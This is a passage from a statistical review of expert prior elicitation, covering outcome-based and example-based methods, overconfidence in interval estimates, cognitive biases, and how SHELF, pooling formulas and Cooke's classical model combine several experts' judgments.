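Hartmann and colleagues tested the procedure on five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of how boys grow. Its parameters include the average adult height, the age of the teenage growth spurt and two rates with no everyday meaning. The students first read a short paragraph of typical heights and ages. In one condition they gave five quantiles for boys' heights at each of four ages, from birth to 17½, and in the other they gave distributions directly for the parameters. The table compares the means of the resulting priors with estimates from real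 growth data.

| | Adult height, from questions about heights | Adult height, from questions about parameters | Age at spurt, from questions about heights | Age at spurt, from questions about parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student 1 | 174.5 cm | 176.2 cm | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Student 2 | 191.7 cm | 172.7 cm | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| Student 3 | 177.1 cm | 174.6 cm | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Student 4 | 174.5 cm | 50.5 cm | 14.7 | 12.9 |
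| Student 5 | 174.4 cm | 159.7 cm | 14.6 | 11.7 |
| Real data | 174.6 cm | 174.6 cm | 14.6 | 14.6 |

For the age at the growth spurt, all five students gave better answers when asked about heights than when asked about the parameter directly. For adult height, which is easy to picture, two of the five did better with direct questions. All five said they were more comfortable judging heights than parameters.

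The spreads of the priors are less encouraging. Student 2's prior for average adult height, based on the height questions, had a mean of 191.7 cm and a standard deviation of about 2 cm, which put the true average about eight standard deviations away. Student 4's mean was almost exactly right, but the standard deviation was below 0.1 cm, which implies far more certainty than a student could have.

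### Why several priors fit the same answers

Part of the explanation may be that a statement about individual outcomes mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an expert's quantiles for the heights of adult men imply a standard deviation of 6.5 cm. Men's heights might vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6 cm, while her uncertainty about the average has a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. Or the two figures might be reversed. Either way the total standard deviation is 6.5 cm, because the variances add (36 + 6.25 = 42.25). Her quantiles therefore fit two very different priors for the average.

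Garthwaite and Dickey separate the two by asking the expert to imagine two experiments under identical conditions and give the median size of the difference between their results. Her uncertainty about the average affects both results equally, so it cancels out. In the height example, the median size of the difference between two men's heights would be about 5.7 cm in the first case and 2.4 cm in the second.

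Yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem. Beta(6,14) and Beta(60,140) both give the next patient a 30% chance of responding, so no question about a single patient can distinguish them. Kadane and colleagues used hypothetical data to tell such priors apart. The facilitator might say, "Imagine that 12 of 20 patients have responded. What chance would you now give the next one?" An expert whose prior is Beta(6,14) should answer 45%, and one whose prior is Beta(60,140) should answer 33%.

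Such questions can mislead because people tend to revise their opinions too little when they get new data. If the physician's belief is Beta(6,14) but she raises her estimate only to 39%, the analyst will conclude that her prior is equivalent to data on about 47 patients instead of 20. Garthwaite and Dickey therefore ask for only one revision in the whole session. They also drop the questions about extreme quantiles, which had often led Kadane and colleagues to implausible estimates.

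The number of hyperparameters grows quickly with the number of coefficients. A joint normal prior on an intercept and a slope has five (two means, two variances and a correlation), so the physician's two risks leave three of them open. With six coefficients there are 27. In simulations with artificial experts, Hartmann and colleagues could recover priors on five or six coefficients once the expert had given risks for about 15 kinds of case, but a human expert may not have 15 separate opinions. Hanson, Branscum and Johnson (2014) observe in *Informative g-Priors for Logistic Regression* that experts are often confident only about the population as a whole, and propose a prior that needs only that judgment.

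Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, a Python package, point out that experts find questions about outcomes easy to interpret, but the answers often constrain the parameters only weakly. They recommend running the search many times from different starting points and showing the expert the range of priors that fit. If she finds some of them implausible, she has more knowledge to give, and the facilitator adds a question that rules them out. If she accepts them all, the analyst can pick one with her or average them. They also warn that if a prior's spread shrinks towards zero during the search, the expert may have given too little information. Student 4's prior for adult height looks like an example.

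### Asking how quantities depend on each other

The calculation with 20 imaginary patients assumed that the physician's beliefs about the two ages were independent, but they may not be. If she learned that the risk at 40 was really 20%, she might well raise her estimate for 70-year-olds too. Bedrick and colleagues give guidelines for choosing cases for which independence is believable, but it remains an assumption. If the two log-odds had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the slope would be 0.038 instead of 0.051, so assuming independence would understate what the physician knows about the effect of age.

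Experts are poor at stating joint probabilities, such as the chance that two risks are both above their medians, so most methods ask about dependence indirectly. One proposal is to ask how likely each pair of quantities is to move in the same direction. With many quantities, the answers can contradict each other. For example, an expert might say that A moves closely with B, and B with C, but that A and C move in opposite directions.

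*Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) uses hypothetical data and asks only for medians once the expert has given a distribution for each case. The facilitator introduces an imaginary result for the first case and asks for new medians for the others, then adds an imaginary result for the second case, and so on. The expert never has to restate an interval, which is harder to do conditionally, or forget a result she has imagined. She can stop early if further results would no longer change her mind. The same session can supply priors for several versions of the model because the questions are about cases, not coefficients.

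Garthwaite and Dickey found a question that needs no hypothetical data. They tell the expert that she must predict the result of an experiment and will get a larger reward for a more accurate prediction. They fix some of the experiment's conditions, and she chooses the rest. Her choice shows where she is most certain, which depends on how her uncertainties about the coefficients are linked. With the two independent beliefs above, the physician is most certain about the log-odds at about age 63. Choosing 50 instead would be evidence against the prior. The question requires predictors that can take any value in a range, so it doesn't work for sex or for a treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't.

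### Building an imaginary dataset

In *PriorWeaver*, a system by Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2026), the expert gives examples instead of the probabilities that all these methods require. To set priors for a model that predicts income from age and education, she creates imaginary people. She can fill in a histogram for each variable, mark out a region in a scatterplot of two variables and have the system generate points there, or link values of all the variables into complete cases. The system then draws 100 random samples of 50 complete cases from her dataset, fits the model to each sample, and fits a distribution to the 100 estimates of each coefficient. These distributions are the priors. The system displays the incomes they predict, so she can compare them with the ones she entered and add or remove people.

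In the user study, 17 people who knew ordinary statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis set priors with *PriorWeaver* and with a baseline in which they drew histograms of the coefficients directly. Both tools showed the same kind of predictions as feedback. One task was to predict exam scores from study hours and attendance, and the other was to predict the weight of gym members from height and exercise. Each participant did one task with each tool.

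With the baseline, 15 of the 17 participants struggled to express what they knew, and 10 mostly guessed and adjusted. Some saw predicted exam scores above 100 and did not know which coefficient to change. With *PriorWeaver*, participants could respond to a strange prediction by adding or deleting cases. They rated it significantly higher for comfort, clarity and ease of expression, and for how well the final priors matched their knowledge. Their first priors were also close to their final ones. However, four participants found the plot for linking several variables tedious or hard to learn, and some had no opinion about how all the variables were related.

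These results concern how faithfully the priors expressed participants' beliefs. *PriorWeaver* does not check whether the beliefs are right. The conversion also has two weaknesses. Every sample contains 50 cases, so the prior carries roughly the weight of 50 observations whether the user is an expert or is guessing. She can scatter her points more widely, but this expresses more variation between people, not more uncertainty about the average. The system also fits each coefficient's distribution separately, which discards the kind of correlation that mattered so much for the intercept and slope. Xiao and colleagues list joint priors as future work.

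### Examples with a plausibility attached

Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, also starts from examples, but each comes with a statement of how plausible it is. The examples are values of the unknown quantity itself, so the method suits a response rate better than a regression coefficient. For example, the physician might name response rates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and say that the second is 0.57 times as plausible as the first and the third 0.16 times. With xᵢ for her examples and zᵢ for their plausibilities, the method chooses λ and a scale factor c to minimise

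$$\sum_i \left( c\, p(x_i \mid \lambda) - z_i \right)^2$$

The factor c is needed because she can judge relative plausibility but not the height of a density curve. Her three answers recover Beta(6,14). If she rounds them to "half" and "a sixth", the result is about Beta(3.4, 9.9), with a mean of 0.25 and the weight of 13 patients instead of 20. Answers this rough require more than three examples.

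Pitcan calculates how inaccurate the plausibilities can be before the analyst would do better to fit a distribution to the examples alone. The limit is a typical error of about 64% for a normal distribution and 66% for a beta. In simulations with 30 examples, it was 58% and 65%. These limits assume that the examples are random draws from the expert's belief. If she deliberately picks a spread of likely and unlikely values, the examples alone are misleading, and the analyst needs the plausibilities.

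Nobody has yet measured the errors people make in this task, so Pitcan used the nearest substitute, 11 datasets in which people estimated how many deaths various causes lead to each year. The estimates differed far less than the true numbers did. In the median dataset, a cause that was 100 times as common as another got an estimate only about 9 times as high. Even after a correction for this, the typical error was between 79% and 197%, above the limit in every dataset. Pitcan argues that judging one's own belief about a single quantity should be easier than recalling death rates.

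When Pitcan simulated experts with errors like these, the method found the centre of a normal distribution to within a quarter of a standard deviation in 72% to 81% of runs, but needed 80 examples. For the shape of a beta distribution, the success rate levelled off at about a third. Compression also makes a normal prior too wide. Suppose an expert's plausibilities are the square roots of what they should be, which is close to the compression in the death estimates. The prior then keeps the right centre but has twice the variance, so it counts for half as much data as it should.

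## How accurate are the intervals that people give?

If an expert is well calibrated, half of her 50% intervals contain the true value. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, tested this by asking people for the quartiles of ten quantities, such as US egg production in 1965. The lower and upper quartiles enclose a 50% interval, but only about 33% of these intervals contained the true value. Psychologists call this overprecision, a kind of overconfidence in which people are too certain that their estimates are accurate. According to Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, people's 90% intervals also contain the true value too rarely, less than half the time.

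People also change their intervals very little when they are asked for a different probability. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, had students give ranges for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore. When the students had to be 50% sure, their ranges contained the truth 29% to 35% of the time. Other students had to be 90% sure, but their ranges were hardly any wider and so contained the truth only about 35% of the time. The level of certainty also had little effect when O'Hagan's course participants gave an upper bound for the drive to Heathrow.

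Overconfidence depends on the subject, though. When Block and Harper asked about things the students had seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, 49% of the 50% ranges contained the true value. The students knew that they knew less about Singapore and gave wider ranges. Their upper limit for an unfamiliar quantity was typically about four times the lower limit, compared with 1.8 times for a familiar one, but these wider ranges were still too narrow. A physician's ranges may likewise be more accurate for a treatment she has prescribed for years than for a new drug.

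### What overconfidence does to the prior

Suppose the physician's knowledge really justifies Beta(6,14), but she gives intervals half as wide around the same mean. The standard deviation of a beta distribution with mean m and an effective sample size of n is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+1}}$$

To halve the standard deviation of her prior, n+1 has to be four times as large, so it rises from 21 to 84. Her prior then counts as much as data from 83 patients instead of 20. After the trial, in which 12 of 20 patients responded, the posterior mean is (0.30 × 83 + 12)/103, or about 0.36, instead of 0.45.

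| Width of her intervals | Her 90% interval | How often such intervals contain the truth | Weight of the prior | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As wide as they should be | 0.15–0.48 | 90% | 20 patients | 0.45 |
| Half as wide | 0.22–0.38 | 58% | 83 patients | 0.36 |
| 40% as wide | 0.24–0.37 | 48% | 130 patients | 0.34 |

The third column assumes that Beta(6,14) correctly describes where the true rate might lie. Halving the intervals is mild compared with the errors in these experiments, where most people's 90% intervals contain the true value less than 58% of the time. The last row uses Soll and Klayman's (2004) estimate that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration requires.

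The problem cannot be seen from the posterior alone. With the half-width prior, the 90% credible interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.44, which looks more precise than the correct analysis but excludes that analysis's estimate of 0.45.

### Do experts do better?

Most of these experiments asked students about trivia. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether experts do better in their own field. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals to give 90% intervals for the answers to 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. When the answers were percentages, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the answers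 were quantities such as enrolment numbers, the figures were 43% and 36%.

The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth than lay people's, and for percentages they were also narrower. A better centre raises the hit rate and a narrower interval lowers it, and in this experiment the two effects nearly cancelled out. An analyst who consults an expert can therefore expect a better median than a lay person would give, but shouldn't assume that the stated spread is better calibrated.

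People who rely on experts seem to overestimate how accurate experts' intervals are. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected the experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time and the novices' about 48%. Their prediction was nearly right for the novices but far too high for the experts.

The experts in this study answered questions they don't normally deal with at work, but professionals doing their usual job have often done little better. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of exchange rate forecasts in which the 90% intervals of experts and well-informed novices contained the later rate 40% to 56% of the time. The best result they cite comes from auditors judging account balances. The auditors' 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything,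 too wide. They had received detailed training in probability and a chance to revise their answers, so their good calibration may come more from the training than from their experience.

### Anchoring, availability and representativeness

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three mental shortcuts that distort judgments of this kind. The shortcuts mostly put the centre of a prior in the wrong place, whereas overconfidence makes the prior too narrow.

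The quartile method relies on the expert's own numbers because people tend to anchor, or adjust too little from a starting number. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10 and 45 when it showed 65. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found larger effects than the original study of those questions had.

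Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to search memory by first letter. Falconer and colleagues give the example of an expert who has recently seen a patient develop blood clots on a new drug and therefore overestimates the risk for everyone.

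Representativeness means judging how likely a case is to belong to a category by how well it fits, while neglecting how common the category is. Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants read that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. This difference should have changed the odds by a factor of more than five, but both sets of participants gave nearly the same probabilities. A physician would make the same mistake if she judged a drug by its resemblance to successful drugs and forgot how many similar candidates had failed.

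Tversky and Kahneman also blamed anchoring for overconfidence. On their account, a person asked for an interval starts from a best guess and doesn't move far enough from it in either direction. Block and Harper pointed out that if this were right, making people write down their best guess first should leave overconfidence unchanged or make it worse.

When students wrote down a guess first, their 50% ranges for unfamiliar quantities contained the truth about 46% of the time, compared with about 35% when they gave only the range. Students who were told to think of a guess but not write it down did no better than those who gave only the range. Seeing another student's guess pulled students' estimates toward it but did not make them significantly more overconfident than students who saw no guess.

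Block and Harper also had some students rate their ability to estimate each quantity on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 4.3 for students who had neither written nor seen a guess, 3.5 for those who had written their own and 5.1 for those who had seen somebody else's. Writing down a guess seems to make people notice how little they know, while reading another person's seems to make them more confident. This is another reason for a facilitator not to suggest values.

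Block and Harper compared a written best guess with no guess, so their experiment doesn't show whether the guess should come before or after the bounds. Their result still raises some doubt about the SHELF procedure, which asks for the bounds first.

### Is the error in the belief or in the question?

In 1999 Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found that people's overconfidence depends on how they are asked about a quantity. People were fairly realistic when they judged the probability of a statement such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants", but extremely overconfident when they had to produce an interval for the population. Psychologists call this format dependence. Judging the probability of a given interval and producing an interval with, for example, a 75% chance of containing the truth should give consistent answers, because both express the same belief.

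Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, made a stricter comparison by using the same intervals for both questions. Twenty participants produced 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the populations of countries. Another 20 saw those intervals and stated the probability that each contained the true population. They overstated the probabilities by about 10 percentage points on average, significantly less than the first group. When the second group then produced their own intervals, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

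Hansson and colleagues explain the difference by how people use their memory. Asked about Burma's population, a person might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. To judge a given interval, she uses the share of the four that fall inside it, which is a nearly unbiased estimate of the probability. To produce a 50% interval, she takes the middle half of her four examples. But a small sample usually varies less than the full set of countries, and its centre usually differs somewhat from the centre of the full set. With four examples, the middle half of the sample contains only about 34% of the full set on average. That is close to the 33% that Alpert and Raiffa observed, although their questions were different. According to this explanation, people recall examples without bias, and their only mistake is to assume that a few examples have the same spread and centre as the full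 set. The model predicts almost no overconfidence for people who judge given intervals, so it doesn't account for all of the 10 points that Hansson and colleagues found.

Another reply is that people don't mean 90% when they give a "90% interval". *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on this research, cites an experiment in which people gave ten such intervals and then estimated how many contained the truth. The average estimate was 6, but someone who is 90% confident in each interval should expect 9. The essay concludes that people are closer to 60% confident in their intervals.

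People may give narrow intervals because they want to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues imagine two estimates of a house's price, $480,000–$520,000 and $200,000–$800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second estimate is right, but many people would still prefer the first. Someone who gives narrow estimates in everyday life may do so in an elicitation too.

This reply explains only some of the error, because people who think that 60% of their intervals are right when only 40% to 50% are right are still overconfident. If the analyst treats the physician's interval as a 90% interval, the fitted curve is too narrow whether she is overconfident or has answered a slightly different question. The distinction does matter for the remedy, because if she has doubts that the question failed to draw out, a better question can get them into the prior.

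### Better questions

One such question is the four-step interval question, which asks for the expert's confidence last. In 2010 Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested it on 79 experts in three studies. Epidemiologists and public health specialists predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. After adjustment to a common confidence level of 80%, the intervals contained the truth 68% of the time, which is 12 points too low but much better than experts usually do. Two of the studies also included a version that asked for an 80% interval from the start. The four-step version did better, but the samples were small and the size of the advantage was quite uncertain.

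The facilitator can also ask about each end of the interval separately. To get an 80% interval, the expert gives one value that she is 90% sure the truth exceeds, and then another that she is 90% sure it falls below. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people were less overconfident when they answered this way. As *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) explains, they suggested that a second question makes people search their memory again and consider more evidence. The quartile method also asks about the two sides separately, so it should share some of this advantage.

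In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge asked each participant to give a probability for every bin, as in the histogram method. The analyst can then add up the probabilities of adjacent bins to get an interval with any probability. In three experiments, this significantly reduced overconfidence compared with asking for a 90% interval, whatever the width of the range or the bins. The same people were also less overconfident when they gave ordinary 90% intervals afterwards. Haran reports in a dissertation on the method that it sometimes eliminated the bias.

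It doesn't always do so. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports preregistered experiments that used the same kind of bins. In the first, 594 people gave probabilities for everyday quantities in American cities, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker. On average, they overstated the probability of the ranges they thought most likely by about 10 percentage points. Telling some of them the median made their answers more accurate, but those who weren't told it did not spread their probabilities any wider, even though they had less information.

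In the third experiment, one group chose the category they thought was the most common of five and stated the probability that a randomly chosen case would be in it. The other group estimated the share of cases in the most common category, whichever that was.

| Question | Average answer | Actual figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is a case to be in the category you chose? | 41% | 28% |
| What share of cases is in the most common category? | 42% | 41% |

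The second group was almost exactly right, so people have a good sense of how spread out commuting times and incomes are. But the first group should have given a clearly lower figure, because any of them might have chosen the wrong category. They described the variation in the world and didn't account for their own ignorance of it, although they could say how sure they were of their choice when asked. Those who were less sure stated lower probabilities, but the surest stated probabilities above the second group's average estimate. These effects cancelled out, so the two groups' averages were nearly equal.

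A physician can make the same mistake with a new drug. She may know that response rates for drugs of this type vary between 0.15 and 0.45, and give that range as her interval. If she isn't sure of the range, her interval should be wider. Using bins won't prompt her to consider this, but the facilitator can, by asking how she knows the range and how wrong it could be.

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) tested a graphical version of the same idea. Participants watched a rapid series of numbers, then either answered questions about it, such as its average or quantiles, or placed balls in bins to show the whole distribution. Statistics calculated from the bins were more accurate than the direct answers. But participants were reporting numbers they had just seen, so the experiment can't show whether drawing a distribution gives a more accurate picture of an expert's uncertainty about something she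 has never seen.

### Warnings, training and correction

In a preliminary experiment, Block and Harper found that describing overconfidence to students had no effect, but explicitly warning them not to be too confident helped. Alpert and Raiffa told their participants how badly people usually do and urged them, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" The table compares these measures with writing down a best guess. The rows from Block and Harper cover only unfamiliar quantities.

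| Measure | Probability asked for | Intervals containing the truth, without the measure | Intervals containing the truth, with the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback and a plea to widen (Alpert and Raiffa) | 50% | 33% | 43% |
| Written warning (Block and Harper) | 50% | 29% | 38% |
| Writing down one's own best guess first (Block and Harper) | 50% | 35% | 46% |
| Writing down one's own best guess first (Block and Harper) | 90% | 35% | 44% |

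All four measures rose by about 10 percentage points. This nearly corrects the 50% intervals, but the 90% intervals are still less than half as reliable as they should be. It is therefore safer to base a prior on quartiles and calculate the 90% interval from the fitted curve than to ask the expert for the 90% interval directly.

The review *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a large amount of practice reduces overconfidence if the feedback is immediate and unambiguous. Weather forecasters get such feedback, since they learn the next day whether it rained. A physician who predicts the response rate of a new drug may wait years to learn the answer, or never learn it. An hour of practice questions before the session gives her some feedback, but on subjects she knows less well than her own.

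The analyst can also widen the intervals after the session without trying to change the expert's mind. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog post on a statistics site, proposes making an intuitive interval one and a half times as wide around the same centre, on a logarithmic scale where appropriate. In its example, an intuitive range of 20,000 to 100,000 for the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady becomes 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure is 89,214, which the original range already contained.

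Widening the intervals by a factor of 1.5 is about right for Alpert and Raiffa's participants. If errors follow a normal distribution, intervals that contain the truth a third of the time have to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain it half the time. But the same factor would make a well-calibrated expert's intervals too wide. It would reduce the physician's prior from 20 patients to about 8, discarding more than half of what she knows, and move the posterior mean from 0.45 to 0.51.

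A better correction would use the expert's own record. Falconer and colleagues describe a method that fits a statistical model to an expert's past estimates of quantities whose true values are now known, then uses the model to correct her new estimates. The method needs enough past estimates, and few physicians have kept any.

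## How are several experts tested and combined?

Falconer and colleagues call it good practice to consult several experts, because a panel represents its field better than any one member does and each member's biases count for less. The model still needs a single prior, so someone has to combine the panel's beliefs into one distribution.

There are two main ways to combine experts' judgments. In SHELF, the experts discuss their differences and agree on a distribution. In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts don't confer. An analyst tests them on questions with known answers and averages their distributions, giving more weight to the experts who did well. Supporters of SHELF think discussion brings out knowledge that averaging can't. Supporters of Cooke's model want evidence that an expert's probabilities deserve trust, and they worry that the most forceful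 person will sway the group.

### Agreement through discussion

A SHELF panel usually has four to eight experts. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan advises organisers not to invite people who hold their opinions too firmly or who would defer to another member. Before the meeting, the organisers compile a dossier of the evidence and ask the experts to add anything missing. Everyone then has the same studies fresh in mind, which counteracts availability bias.

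Each expert first writes down her plausible range and quartiles privately, as the physician did. The facilitator then shows all the fitted distributions and asks the experts to explain their differences. If the physician's median is 0.29 and a colleague's is 0.50, the colleague may be thinking of a trial in milder cases. Once they discover this, one or both may change their minds. Averaging the two medians would not resolve the misunderstanding.

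Experts seldom agree fully, even after long discussion, and pressing them to agree would produce a compromise that none of them believes. The facilitator therefore asks them what a rational impartial observer (RIO) would believe after seeing their individual judgments and hearing the discussion. RIO would see some merit in every expert's view, but more in some than in others. O'Hagan reports that experts at his meetings have always reached agreement on RIO's distribution.

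The group usually answers in a different format from the one the experts used alone. If the experts gave quartiles individually, the facilitator names three values and asks the group what probability RIO would give to the quantity being above or below each. If the facilitator asked for RIO's median instead, the experts would be likely to haggle over their own medians.

Discussion also creates new risks, because junior members may defer to senior ones and the wish to agree can make a group overconfident (groupthink). In July 2014, O'Hagan led a meeting for the UK Department of Health about how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The five experts agreed on a 20% probability of a rise above 4%, although only one of them had put it below 25% when working alone. O'Hagan recalls that they had reasons for this, but nobody wrote them down, so a reader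 can't tell whether the experts learned from each other or just became overconfident.

### Averaging by formula

An analyst who wants to combine distributions without a meeting can pool them, usually in one of two ways. With fᵢ for expert i's distribution and weights wᵢ that add up to one, the linear pool is the weighted average

$$f(\theta) = \sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)$$

and the logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

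$$f(\theta) \propto \prod_i f_i(\theta)^{w_i}$$

The two can give very different priors when experts disagree. Suppose the physician's belief is Beta(6,14), with a mean of 0.30, and a more optimistic colleague's is Beta(14,6), with a mean of 0.70. The table shows the results of pooling them with equal weights. The last row shows the result of averaging their quantiles instead, so its 5% quantile, for example, is halfway between theirs.

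| | Shape | 90% credible interval | Chance that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | Beta(6,14) | 0.15–0.48 | 16% |
| Colleague | Beta(14,6) | 0.52–0.85 | 16% |
| Linear pool | Two peaks, near 0.28 and 0.72 | 0.18–0.82 | 16% |
| Logarithmic pool | Beta(10,10) | 0.32–0.68 | 63% |
| Averaged quantiles | One peak, at 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 | 67% |

The linear pool is the right prior if one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which. The logarithmic pool puts most of its probability on rates that both experts think unlikely. It also assigns zero probability to any value that either expert considers impossible.

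Averaging quantiles is the easiest method, and analysts often use it without noticing that it narrows the combined distribution. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report how quantile averaging performed in 33 studies where the experts had also answered questions with known answers. In 18 of them, a test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the averaged distributions were well calibrated.

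The linear pool's weakness is that it can have a strange shape. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, elicited priors from three specialists for a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Their equally weighted pool implied that the test would probably detect either about 80% or nearly 100% of one group of patients, but probably not about 90%, a pattern no one on the panel had reason to believe.

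### When experts share the same errors

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. Suppose the error in each expert's best estimate has the same variance, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n estimates then reduces the variance as much as averaging this number of independent estimates would:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Experts on the panel | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 | Worth, if ρ = 0.67 |
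| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The value of a panel can never exceed 1/ρ, however many experts join it. Experts in the same field read the same papers, so we should expect high correlations. Williams and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Wilson that found correlations of 0.67 or higher in 93% of the studies it covered. In their own panel, the three pairs of experts had correlations of 0.68, −0.02 and −0.63, but these figures are rough because they come from only ten questions.

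Shared knowledge also affects how much weight the pooled prior should have. Suppose two physicians start from the flat Beta(1,1), and each has seen 18 patients take the drug, 5 of whom responded. Each now holds Beta(6,14). If they saw different patients, they have seen 36 in total, with 10 responses, and their joint prior should be Beta(11,27). If they saw the same patients, it should still be Beta(6,14). Both pooling formulas give Beta(6,14) in either case, so they ignore half the evidence if the patients were different. Multiplying the two distributions gives Beta(11,27) in either case, so it counts each patient twice if the patients were the same. The analyst therefore has to ask the physicians where their beliefs come from, which is a standard part of a SHELF discussion.

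### Cooke's test

In the classical model, the analyst asks each expert for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the quantities of interest and of some test quantities, called seed variables. The analyst knows the true values of the seed variables, or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas.

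An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall in these ranges with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Write N for the number of test questions and s for the shares of true values that actually fell in each range. The mismatch is

$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where a range with no true values contributes zero. The sum is the relative information of s with respect to p. For a well-calibrated expert and independent questions, the mismatch approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives to a mismatch at least as large as the expert's. It is therefore a p-value, and a high one is good.

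Here are two experts who each answered ten questions:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Mismatch | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected shares | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Expert A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

For Expert A, the sum is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or 0.75, and multiplying by 20 gives 15.0. Six of the ten true values fell outside A's 90% intervals, which would hardly ever happen to a well-calibrated expert. Two fell outside B's, one more than expected, but B's score of 0.83 is still the highest possible with ten questions, because the expected 4.5 true values can't fall in each middle range.

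An expert could score well by giving very wide intervals, so Cooke adds an information score for narrowness. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. With rᵢ for the fraction of this range that lies between the expert's neighbouring quantiles, the information is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

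and the score is the average over all the questions. Suppose the extended range for a response rate is 0.05 to 0.65. An expert who gives the physician's quantiles of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.48 gets 0.31. One who gives 0.22, 0.30 and 0.38, an interval half as wide, gets 0.90.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If Expert A averages 0.90 for information and Expert B 0.31, the products are about 0.0016 and 0.25, so A gets less than 1% of the weight despite giving narrower intervals. The analyst also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, usually the one that makes the combined distribution score best on the test questions. On the motor neurone disease panel, one expert got no weight and the other two got 0.52 and 0.48.

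In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. But weighting the experts only chooses among the intervals they have given and doesn't widen any of them. In 7 of the studies, even the best expert failed the calibration test at the 5% level. O'Hagan also objects to using the 5% and 95% quantiles, because people judge them poorly.

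### Does weighting by test results help?

Weighting experts by performance seemed to work better than weighting them equally in early studies, where the weighted pool scored higher in 44 of 45 cases. But Dong and colleagues point out that the score was calibration times information, the same product that determines the weights. The analysts also scored the pools on the questions they had used to set the weights.

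In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether the advantage of Cooke's weights over equal weights would hold on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by luck alone about one time in five.

Cooke (2008) argued in *Response to discussants* that this test is biased, because removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, and the test then scores the reweighted pool on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight, and their pool gives heads a probability of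 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. A removed head also gets a probability of 0.32.

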